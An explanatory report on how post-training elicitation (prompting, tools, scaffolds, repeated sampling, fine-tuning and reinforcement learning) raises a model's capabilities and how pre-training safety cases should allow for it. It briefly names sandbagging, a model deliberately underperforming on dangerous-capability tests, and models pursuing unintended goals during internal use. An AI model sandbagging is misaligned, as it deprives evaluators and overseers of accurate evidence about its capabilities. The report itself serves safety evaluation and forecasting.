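# Accounting for post-training elicitation gains when forecasting a frontier model's dangerous capabilities

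## What are elicitation gains and why do forecasts need them?

An elicitation gain is a rise in an AI model's measured capability without a new pre-training run, the long and costly first stage of building a model. A model can complete tasks it previously failed when people give it better instructions, connect it to a web browser or a command line, train it further on chosen examples, or let it work longer on each problem. Such work, called elicitation, aims to make a model perform as well as it can.

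Such gains matter to anyone predicting whether a planned model will be dangerous, for example because it could help a novice make a biological weapon or break into computer networks without human help. A forecast made before training can be right about the model's score at release and still be wrong about what the same model does a year later, when people have found better ways to use it.

### How developers build and test a model

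The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes model development in stages. In pre-training, a developer trains a neural network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound for weeks or months. This adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections, called weights, and produces a base model. Post-training then refines the base model for use. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three methods: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers; training on human preferences between answers; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's attempts and training reinforces the ones that pass.

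Inference is running a trained model, and the inference budget is the computation, usually counted in tokens, that a user allows for one task. A model that acts in many steps also needs a scaffold, the program around it that handles its tools and memory. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, progress since January 2025 has come increasingly from post-training and inference computation, whereas earlier progress came largely from bigger models and more data. A growing share of a model's final ability is therefore added after pre-training.

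Evaluators test for dangerous capabilities with tasks that an attacker, or a model acting alone, would have to master. In 2024 the nonprofit evaluator METR published an example protocol whose tasks range from two-minute questions to a job that would take a skilled person about 128 hours. That job is to find a weakness in a network, write a worm to exploit it, and turn the network into a botnet, a set of hijacked computers under one controller. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards or a halt.

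Test results of this kind are used as evidence in safety cases. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses this term for a structured argument that a system is safe to train or deploy in a specified setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence, and the scope within which the argument holds. The simplest argument is inability, meaning that tests show the system is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. A developer makes a pre-training safety case before training a model, to cover both the training and the later use. This case can also rest on inability, but there is no model to test yet, so a forecast has to replace the test results.

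### Why the release-day score is not enough

A company board or regulator may have to decide whether a training run can start. Once the run ends, the weights exist, and that is hard to undo. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that a company can end the risks from public or internal use by stopping that use. Someone could still steal the weights. Harm can also begin well before release, if employees misuse the model or if it pursues unintended goals while working inside the company. Developers use their best models internally first. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which has advanced abilities relevant to cyberattack and was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

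The period of exposure thus starts around the end of training, or somewhat earlier, and lasts as long as anyone holds a usable copy. The board needs to know the highest capability that anyone with access will reach during that period. The release-day score is a single measurement that one team made near the start of it.

Under METR's protocol, the evaluator measures a score and then adjusts it upward for what might happen if the developer takes the action being considered. The adjustment for training a larger model has to account for possessing the resulting weights, while the adjustment for publishing weights covers the fine-tuning that strangers might do. The same measured score can therefore be low enough to allow one action but too high to allow another.

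### Three quantities that people lump together

Suppose a company is worried about autonomous hacking and measures it by time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The company's threshold is 8 hours. Before training, its forecasters predict a horizon of 2 hours on release day, which seems comfortably below the threshold by a factor of four. After training, the company's testers measure 2.5 hours. Another team could have reached 4 hours using the best prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning known that same week, but the company doesn't ask another team to try. Eighteen months later, outsiders get the model to 10 hours with a scaffold and a fine-tuning recipe that did not exist at release.

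The forecast was out by a factor of five, and the factor has three parts: 1.25 × 1.6 × 2.5.

The 1.25 is error in predicting the release score, and a model may score either higher or lower than predicted. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, traces much of the problem to individual capabilities being harder to predict than overall loss, which is a model's average error at predicting text. Forecasters can extrapolate overall loss from smaller training runs, but the same kind of extrapolation fails when a capability appears abruptly during training, as sometimes happens.

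The 1.6 is the elicitation gap, the difference between what the test measured and what the model could have done with better elicitation available at the time. Many of its causes are mundane. In its 2024 guidelines on elicitation, METR mentions agent software that accidentally cuts off the task instructions, refusals on ethical grounds that a little fine-tuning would remove, and a model that hands in its answer unchecked with plenty of its token budget left. A less mundane cause is sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test. The standard in METR's protocol is a practical one: could another team rapidly and predictably improve the score? (The "evaluation gap" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is something else, and mostly runs the opposite way. It refers to systems that do well on tests and worse in real use.)

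The remaining 2.5 comes from later gains, which include gains from methods invented after release and from falling prices, even where the method is old. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that the dollar cost of reaching a given capability falls rapidly over time, so an inference budget that no attacker could afford at release may be cheap two years later. It is also getting harder to say at what point a larger budget stops helping. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes models that keep improving when they use more computation on a task than they used on any task in training. Testing such a model only up to its training-time budget does not establish an upper limit on its capabilities.

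Keeping the three separate is useful because the company can respond to each differently. It learns its release error on release day and can use it to correct the next forecast. It can shrink the elicitation gap by spending more on testing or by inviting a second team. Testing at release cannot reveal methods that have not been invented yet, so the company can estimate later gains only from the record of earlier models and its judgment about whether new models will follow the same pattern.

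Combining the two kinds of gain also makes the record misleading. Anyone who looks back at the hypothetical model after eighteen months sees its horizon rise from 2.5 hours to 10 and may report that new methods quadrupled it. But evaluators could have measured 4 hours in the first week, and showing this later would require rerunning the old model with the best tools of its release date. Forecasters can also count gains twice. If they extrapolate from past models that evaluators had elicited thoroughly, their prediction already includes most of what a careful second team would find, and a separate allowance for that gap would count it again.

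European regulators make nearly the same division. Under the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the voluntary code of practice for the EU's AI Act, developers should keep a safety margin between the assessed capability and the threshold. They should also take into account capability improvements after the assessment, under-elicitation in the tests, and the historical accuracy of similar assessments, as well as possible safeguard failures, which are separate from what the model can do.

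### Who can add gains

How large the later gains become depends on who gets to work on the model, and with what.

| Form of access | Who can add gains | What they can change | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Everything, including large new reinforcement-learning runs | Test each change, or stop |
| Hosted model | Customers | Prompts, tools, scaffolds and inference budget; fine-tuning where the developer offers it | Limit or end access |
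| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Everything, within their computing power and skill | Nothing that reaches existing copies |
| Stolen closed weights | The thieves and whoever receives copies | The same as for open weights | Nothing that reaches existing copies, and the theft may go unnoticed |

Customers of a hosted model cannot access its weights, but they can still find ways to elicit more from it. METR notes that even with strong guarantees against theft, it is hard to put an upper bound on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve, and that wide deployment means many users trying many approaches. The developer can end customers' gains on its service by ending their access.

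Holders of open weights can go much further. The software company Cognition took Kimi K3, an open-weight model already trained extensively with reinforcement learning for coding, and trained it further. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that this added 5 to 6 points on many benchmarks. So a developer cannot assume that its own post-training has brought out all the performance the weights can support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also stresses that nobody can recall an open-weight model and that its safeguards are easier to remove.

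Thieves have the same technical options as these holders, though perhaps not the same resources. Lambert observes that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming too expensive for many groups. This should limit what a small criminal gang can add to a stolen model, but it limits a hostile state much less. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is cheaper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading systems. A thief with modest resources could use this method to benefit from post-training that another developer paid for.

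Some late gains will matter less than their size suggests, because an attacker has little reason to improve an old stolen model if a much stronger one is by then free to download. The EU's *Safety & Security Chapter* uses this reasoning to exempt a model from its security commitment when a more capable one is openly available. But a case made before training can't rely on this, because the planned model may well be more capable than any public model when the run starts.

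A safety case has to account for changes in how people can access a model during its life. A case that assumes customers can only prompt a hosted model and build tools around it no longer holds once the weights leak. The developer has to argue either that theft is very unlikely or that the model would stay below the threshold even if it were stolen.

### Elicitation or new training?

The term "elicitation gain" is disputed, mainly because of reinforcement learning. The coding company Cursor writes in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further on the same pre-trained model, and that post-training used more computation than had gone into pre-training the base model. Any improvement counts as an elicitation gain under the definition at the top of this section because no new pre-training took place, even though it is odd to describe this training as drawing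 out what was already there.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose to settle the matter by effect. They call a change elicitation if it makes behaviours more likely that the model could already produce within a practical budget, and creation if it brings new behaviours within reach. Neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning falls on one side by nature. A common form of reinforcement learning rewards good answers while penalising drift from the base model, and its ideal outcome is

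q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

where p₀(y) is the base model's probability of giving answer y, R(y) is the reward for that answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the base model gives the right answer one time in a thousand, the reward is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the model gets it right about 96% of the time. On a test with one attempt per question this looks like a new ability, though by Li and Liu's criterion it is elicitation. An answer with a base probability of one in a trillion would stay out of reach.

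Experiments can probe the difference by giving the base model many attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model failed before reinforcement learning and solved after it. The model from before reinforcement learning solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The results in *KARL* (2026), on agents that search for information, suggest the opposite. After three rounds of training, the model did better with two attempts than the base model did with sixteen, though the base model might have caught up with a few hundred.

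*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a real expansion as solving at least one problem that the base model cannot solve with any number of attempts. But, as Li and Liu observe, a language model gives some tiny probability to a vast range of outputs, so with unlimited attempts almost nothing is strictly impossible. What counts as a real expansion therefore has to depend on a budget of attempts. Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that it also depends on the base model, specifically on whether its samples ever include complete solutions and whether it has the component skills. In Qu's tests on small models, some had every component skill and still failed to improve, because no complete solution appeared during training for the reward to reinforce.

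California lawmakers have classified fine-tuning both as part of training and as a modification made after it. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as the law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A 2024 bill, SB 1047, instead grouped fine-tuning with access to tools and integration into other software as "post-training modification", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

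Whether reinforcement learning counts as elicitation or training changes what a safety margin must cover. If all of it counts as elicitation and the forecast describes the base model, the margin has to cover a stage that may cost more than pre-training did. If it counts as training, the forecast can include whatever the developer has planned, and the margin can be smaller. A sensible approach is to include the planned reinforcement learning in the predicted score at release and count any further reinforcement learning as a later gain. The developer could then make a new safety case before its next large run. People who hold a copy of the weights won't make one, so the original margin has to cover whatever reinforcement learning they can afford, whether it counts as elicitation or training.

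## How does a trained model become more capable?

A model can fail a task even though its weights hold most of what the task needs. It may answer before working the problem out, lack a fact that a web search would find, or lose track of its progress in a long task. It may also produce the right answer only once in twenty tries, with no way to identify which answer is right. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) sorts the remedies into five kinds: prompting, tools, scaffolding, choosing among solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. It calls these techniques post-training enhancements. Most working agents combine several of them.

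### Prompts and tools

A language model writes one token at a time and does roughly the same amount of computation for each. If it has to answer a long sum straight away, it can use only the computation for a few tokens. Step-by-step prompting, known as chain of thought, has the model write out intermediate results first, which gives it more computation and lets it use each result in the next step. This helps with problems that need several steps in sequence, such as arithmetic and logic puzzles, and it usually helps large models more than small ones.

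Putting a few solved examples in the prompt addresses a different failure. A base model continues whatever text it receives, and it may not continue a bare question the way the user wants. The examples show it the format and the method. Both techniques require only the ability to send the model text, and anyone can copy a good prompt once it is published.

Tools supply what the weights lack, such as recent facts, exact arithmetic or a way to run code. The model writes a command in an agreed format, an outside program executes it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The benefit may be limited to some tasks. Davidson and colleagues describe Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a question-answering system and a translator. It improved on factual, mathematical and date questions but hardly at all on translation.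 Tools can also make a new kind of task possible. In another of their examples, researchers connected GPT-4 to laboratory robots, and from a one-line request the agent searched the literature, wrote the robot code and carried out chemical syntheses. Davidson and colleagues express other gains as equivalent training compute, but they give no figure for cases like this because the model can't do the task at all without tools.

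### Scaffolds

A model that writes a program in a single answer, without running it, will miss errors that the first run would expose. A scaffold lets the model see such results by putting it in a loop. The scaffold sends the goal and the current state, the model chooses an action such as a shell command, and the scaffold runs the command and appends the output. The loop repeats until the model signals that the job is finished or the budget runs out.

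Some tasks are impossible without this loop. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* gives the example of searching for the nationality of a film's director. The second search needs the director's name, which the first search returns, so a model that can search only once per attempt will not find the answer by making more attempts.

Long jobs also run into the limit of the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. A scaffold can save notes to files and retrieve them later, or replace old text with a summary. Voyager, a Minecraft agent that Davidson and colleagues describe, saved working code for each skill in a library and reused it in later tasks. In another design, Reflexion, the model responds to a failed attempt by writing a note on what went wrong, and the scaffold adds the note to the next prompt.

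A scaffold can also run several agents. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as a system in which one orchestrator plans the task, creates subagents as needed, and combines their results. The subagents work in parallel and can have different tools and contexts. A swarm should help most when a task divides easily, such as searching a large codebase for weaknesses, and less when each step depends on the one before.

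Building a scaffold takes programming skill but no access to the weights. Running one can be expensive because it may call the model many times. One tree-search agent in the 2023 survey considers five options at each of eight levels and calls the model twice per option, for a total of 80 calls on one programming problem. A scaffold's performance also depends on the model it uses. In early tests of autonomous replication reported in the same survey, agents could generally find a password in a file system, but none managed to create a Bitcoin wallet.

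### Choosing among many attempts

A model normally chooses each token partly at random, so a second attempt at the same problem can come out differently. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a p = 0.05 chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k = 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The user pays twenty times as much per problem but doesn't train the model further.

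*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated attempts on real software bugs. An open-weight DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each. With 250 attempts each, at least one attempt was correct for 56% of them, a share the paper calls "coverage". The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Five attempts per bug with DeepSeek also fixed more bugs than one attempt with GPT-4o, at less than a third of the price.

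The 64% figure holds only if the model has the same 5% chance of solving every problem. A model that succeeds 10% of the time on half the problems and never on the rest would also score 5%, but twenty tries would raise its coverage only to 44%. If the model always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the others, retrying adds nothing. Real benchmarks mix easy, hard and nearly impossible problems. As *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains, the chance of failing any one problem falls exponentially with more tries, but a long tail of very hard problems makes the average success rate improve much more slowly.

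In other words, attempts are correlated, so if the first nineteen have failed, the twentieth probably will too. *UpSkill* (2026) suggests counting an "effective number of attempts", by analogy with a correction used in survey statistics. Its standard form is k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of attempts and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ = 0.2, twenty attempts count as about four, and the 64% falls to 19%. The correction is crude, but it shows how quickly the gain shrinks. Rewording the prompt may not help much. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that failures remained highly correlated within one model and that the choice of prompt had a negligible effect. Switching models made more difference, though different models still often failed on the same inputs.

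Someone also has to recognise the correct answer. A user who picks one of the twenty at random is back to a 5% chance of being right. Taking the most common answer works only if the right one turns up more often than any single wrong one. On a set of mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4% by going from 100 attempts to 10,000. Over the same range, the selection method that improved most raised the accuracy of the final answers from 40.5% to 41.4%. The same problem occurs with more recent models. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 attempts to 16 raised coverage from 60% to 69% on a hard problem set, while the accuracy of the selected answers stayed at 38%.

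An imperfect check limits the gain from repeated tries. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed this for code, where a wrong program can still pass its tests. Suppose a check passes every right answer and one wrong answer in twenty. If a model is right 5% of the time, only 51% of the answers that pass will be right. A user who accepts the first passing answer will get a correct result 45% of the time with up to twenty tries, and no more than 51% of the time with unlimited tries. In the paper's experiments, weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed, so some of them could not match a single attempt by a stronger model, however many tries they had. When accepting a wrong program carried a penalty, the best number of tries was often below ten.

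Repeated attempts should therefore add more to some dangerous capabilities than to others. A hacker can quickly and reliably test exploit code on a private copy of the target software. Testing a biological protocol means carrying it out in a laboratory, and every failed attempt uses up time and materials.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Fine-tuning on demonstrations helps when the model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it in the required way. WebGPT, another system in the 2023 survey, learned to answer questions with a browser by training on about 6,200 recordings of people doing so. Fine-tuning can also add specialist material. Google trained a general model on 118 gigabytes of scientific text with its mathematical notation intact to produce Minerva. The training improved its results far more on hard mathematics than on easier science tests. A stronger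 model can also supply the demonstrations, though not for the strongest model in existence.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no demonstrations, but it does need tasks that a program can check, and the model has to succeed at some of them at least occasionally. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) reports that an agent trained this way shifted towards more specialised tools, with general-purpose shell commands falling from 22.6% to 13.9% of all tool calls. The agent also became better at checking its own work and recovering from failed commands, although recovery remained its weakest skill.

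The compute required varies enormously. Most of the figures here are 2023 estimates by Davidson and colleagues, but the upper end for reinforcement learning comes from Cursor's more recent run.

| Technique | One-time cost, as a share of pre-training | Cost per use, compared with a plain answer | Access and skill needed | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | None | Up to 10 times | Text access, little skill | Most multi-step problems |
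| Worked examples | None | 5 to 50 times | Text access, little skill | Many tasks, by very different amounts |
| Tool use | About 0.01% to 0.1% if the model needs fine-tuning | Little or no increase | Text access and some programming; weights for fine-tuning | Tasks that the tool serves |
| Tree-search scaffold | None | 80 to 100 times | Text access, solid programming | Tasks where a program or model can judge partial progress |
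| 100 attempts with a trained checker | About 0.05% | 200 times | A model to fine-tune as the checker, machine-learning skill | The domain the checker knows |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations or text | About 0.01% to 10% | No increase | Weights or a fine-tuning service, good data | Mostly the domain of the data |
| Reinforcement learning | From about 0.2% to more than 100% | Depends on whether answers become longer | Weights or a fine-tuning service, checkable tasks, machine-learning skill | Mostly the trained tasks and similar ones |

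### Does reinforcement learning reveal abilities or teach them?

If post-training only brings out what a base model can already do, its gains have a ceiling that someone could try to measure on release day, but the gains may not have such a ceiling if post-training teaches new abilities.

Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* explains the first view by comparing a base model to a Formula 1 chassis. Teams start the year with a new chassis and engine, then spend the season getting more speed out of them. Similarly, the developers of one small open model raised its average score from 35 to 48 by improving post-training while leaving most of the pre-training unchanged.

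Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models repeated attempts at problems in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models when both had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. Training had made the models more likely to succeed on problems they could already solve, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve at all.

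Lucky guesses could explain some of this. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that faulty reasoning can produce the right number, and that more attempts give more chances for this to happen. Counting only answers with correct reasoning, it found a benefit from training at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had checked for luck by reading the base model's solutions to its 25 hardest solvable school problems, and found at least one sound derivation for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in code, where it is very hard to pass the tests by guessing. Luck is therefore probably not the main explanation, but the hand-checked sample is small.

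*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, October 2026) compared 20 trained models with the models they started from and divided each gain into three parts: finishing before the token budget runs out, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight tries. The last part never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and just 3.5% of these apparent successes held up on resampling or reading. The starting models already produced long reasoning, mostly through distillation, so the comparison doesn't measure what that earlier stage added.

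Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a base model and its trained version side by side on 120 competition problems. They used the trained model's choice of next token wherever the two models' preferences differed, which was about 4% of the time, and let the base model write everything else. Training had raised the success rate from 10% to 19.3%, and this mixture recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright" alone recovered 35% of the gain. So the base model can do nearly all of the work once it is steered at a few points. But knowing what to do at those points may be the ability that training taught.

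The best evidence that post-training can teach a model new skills comes from experiments where the researchers know exactly what the model saw in pre-training. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pre-trained a model on chains of simple symbol-rewriting rules, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. According to the abstract in the ICML listing, which is titled *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, the trained model solved new problems that the pre-trained one rarely solved even with far more attempts. Yuan, Chen and colleagues likewise concluded in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that models acquire new skills by combining old ones.

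Researchers disagree about what a model must already have learned before reinforcement learning can teach it to combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had the separate skills but had seen no examples of combining them gained nothing from reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on two-part problems, it learned to solve problems with three to five parts. *Select and Improve* notes that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose models needed only the separate skills. A small set of well-chosen examples might therefore make possible a gain that a forecaster would miss by testing reinforcement learning alone.

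Results from agents also give some support to the view that reinforcement learning teaches new abilities, though the numbers are small. On 100 questions that needed two linked searches, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* reports five that the trained model could solve and the base model missed in all 64 attempts, and one for which the reverse was true. On mathematics without tools, there were three of each. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a more deliberate way to extend the base model's range. The method finds problems at the edge of that range, provides guidance from a teacher on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Scores rose both with one attempt and with 256. The teacher's guidance comes from outside the model, much as in distillation, which Yue and colleagues agree can add new reasoning.

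On the revealing view, an evaluator can estimate the ceiling on what training can achieve by giving the base model hundreds of attempts at each task and checking the answers reliably. The gap between that result and the trained model's single-attempt score is how much better training could add. Yue and colleagues found a large gap for all six common algorithms they measured, so even an evaluator who holds the revealing view has no reason to expect small gains. On the teaching view, no such test sets a limit, and the gain depends on how much computing power, how many suitable tasks and which teachers are available to whoever later holds the weights.

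Long tasks weaken the ceiling even if the revealing view is right. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the job about once in five billion attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 98% per step, it completes the job about 13% of the time. The model could already do every step before training, but no evaluator would have seen it complete the job. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues similarly that training on solvable component tasks lets a model build reasoning paths that the base model did not have. Many of the most worrying tasks, such as breaking into a network and moving through it undetected, are long.

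Most of the evidence for a ceiling comes from mathematics problems and from models with at most 32 billion parameters. It supports a rough upper limit on how much a modest training run can add on short, checkable questions, but it is little help in predicting the effect of a large run on long agent tasks.

### How scaffolding moves into the model

Chain of thought began as something users put in their prompts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how later models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length without a user asking for it. Developers now also train models to summarise old context and manage subagents. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced OpenAI's first model trained to work across several context windows by compacting its own history, and OpenAI reported seeing it work on single tasks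 for more than 24 hours. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes how Moonshot, a Chinese company, used reinforcement learning to train the orchestrator of its Kimi K2.5 model, which can direct up to 100 subagents.

The usual method is to run the model with outside help, reward the successful runs or train the model to copy them, and then take the help away. In *SpatialCLI* (2026), a model that trained with spatial-reasoning tools and then learned to manage without them scored 72.7 unaided, compared with 52.7 for a model that had reinforcement learning without the tools. *SkillScaffold* (2026) does something similar with written advice, given mainly on tasks the model kept failing. On tasks where the advice had helped early in training, the model's unaided performance later rose sharply, by 65 percentage points in one simulated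 science environment. Part of that improvement may come from the extra training.

A forecaster who estimates a margin from past gains can count some of those gains twice. Suppose a scaffold doubled the time horizon of last year's model from two hours to four. The developer trains the next model inside that scaffold, and at release it reaches five hours with only a simple loop around it. The old scaffold may now add very little. If the forecaster predicts the release score from recent models and then doubles it to allow for scaffolding, the forecast would count part of the original doubling twice. The margin needs to cover only techniques that the developer has not yet trained into the model.

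Training a model on its scaffolded runs does not capture all of the scaffold's benefit in the weights. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) reports that a model with 1.7 billion parameters solved 43.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems in a scaffold that made 85 calls per problem. When the same model was trained on transcripts of those runs, its score in a single pass without the scaffold levelled off near 36%. Letting training adjust more of the weights added only 2.2 points, but switching to a model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap.

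Gai and colleagues trace this to the number of steps a model can carry out in sequence. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits the sequential steps it can perform for each token, whereas an outside loop can run for as long as the problem requires. They prove a version of this for deciding whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links. A model of fixed depth that writes only a short chain of reasoning can't solve every case, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory holds, but a simple search loop around an even weaker model can. In a separate experiment on arithmetic, a model trained to write longer reasoning matched and then overtook one with a search scaffold. A larger successor, or one with more room to reason, can therefore do more of a scaffold's work itself than the model the scaffold was built for.

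## How much training compute are the gains worth?

If a web browser raises a model's score on a trivia test by 10 points and a trained checker raises its score on a mathematics test by 8, the scores don't show which technique helped more, because a point may be much harder to gain on one test than on the other. In their December 2023 survey, Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without the technique.

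Expressing gains as multiples of training compute is useful for forecasting because planned compute is one of the few things a developer knows about a model in advance. If an enhancement improves performance as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, a forecaster can treat a planned run of 10²⁶ operations as a run of 10²⁷. Forecasters call the adjusted figure effective compute.

### From test scores to a ratio

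The definition has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C, spending it as efficiently as possible, and measure its score p without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* of a model that had the same training compute and also has the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

compute-equivalent gain = C′/C

Only the third step is difficult. Nobody is likely to train a much larger model just to find out how much training compute it takes to match the enhanced one, so an evaluator has to estimate C′ from existing models.

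One way to express a gain as training compute is to use the trend in test scores as compute increases. Suppose that every tenfold increase in training compute adds 20 points on some test, and that an enhancement adds 14. Fourteen points are 0.7 of a tenfold step, so the enhancement is worth about 5 times as much training compute (10^0.7). Davidson and colleagues used this method for a checker trained on human judgements of each step in a solution, where an ordinary checker is trained only on whether the final answer was right. The change added 8 points. A model with about 200 times the training compute had scored 20 points higher with an ordinary checker, so the change was worth about 8 times as much compute (200^(8/20)).

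The other way to estimate the gain is to find a small enhanced model that beats a large plain one. Toolformer, the small model with five tools, outscored GPT-3 on factual, mathematical and date questions, even though GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. Toolformer's gain on those questions is therefore equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training compute. It may be higher, because Toolformer might also have beaten a model larger than GPT-3.

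### What the 2023 estimates measured

On tests that suit each technique, Davidson and colleagues estimate that the typical gain equals that from multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. Their estimates vary, even for a single technique.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pre-training | Cost per use, compared with a plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions; none on translation | About 0.1% | No increase |
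| WebGPT's browser | Over 13 on questions that need long answers | About 0.01% | No increase |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one broad test; about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on many tests | None | Up to 10 times |
| LATS, a tree-search scaffold | Over 10 on short programming problems | None | About 80 times |
| A checker that picks from 100 answers | Over 26 on school mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times |
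| Step-by-step feedback for the checker | About 8, on top of an ordinary checker | About 0.001% | No increase |
| Minerva's scientific training text, with majority voting | Over 2,000 on two hard mathematics tests; over 6 on two easier tests, one of school mathematics and one of mixed science and mathematics | About 10% | Over 64 times on the first pair, over 16 on the second |
| InstructGPT's training on demonstrations and human preferences | Over 3,900 on following instructions; over 130 on three other tests; none on many more | About 0.3% | No increase |

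Many of the figures marked "over" depend on which model sizes happened to exist. GPT-3 came in versions with 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a ratio of 26, which is why 26 appears for both worked examples and the checker. The 9 for chain of thought is the ratio between two sizes of Google's PaLM model, 540 billion and 62 billion parameters. In each case the smaller model with the enhancement beat the larger one without it, and there was no even larger model to compare it with.

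Davidson and colleagues use the word "over" to mark their estimates as lower bounds, but the choice of tests and comparisons pushed the estimates up. They ran no experiments and instead took results from published papers, whose writers had reason to show their technique on the tests where it worked best. When a paper allowed several comparisons on one test, Davidson and colleagues normally kept the one with the largest gain. A typical entry is therefore a lower bound for a test on which the technique did unusually well, and the gain on tasks in general may be smaller.

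The estimate for chain of thought shows how much the choice of models and tests can matter. Google had trained the largest PaLM model on too little text for its size, so the extra compute improved it less than it should have, which made chain of thought look better by comparison. The survey's appendix repeats the estimate with results from Anthropic models that probably had a better balance of size and data. On seven of eight tests, the gain was between 1.2 and 2. On the eighth it was 0.05, a meaningless figure, because the larger plain model had done worse than the smaller one. The new tests also involved less mathematics, where chain of thought helps most, so the fall from 9 to less than 2 isn't all due to better-trained models.

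A gain can also be large because extra training compute does little to raise scores on the test. In the worked example, tenfold compute added 20 points. If it had added only 5, the same 14-point improvement would count as a gain of 10^2.8, or about 630. When the slope comes from few models, small differences in their scores can greatly change the estimated gain. On a test of linked factual questions, LATS scored 39 points more than a simpler agent, and a tenfold increase in compute seemed to add 15 points, so the survey gives a gain of about 400. That slope rests on two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If their scores had been 20 points apart, the gain would have been about 90.

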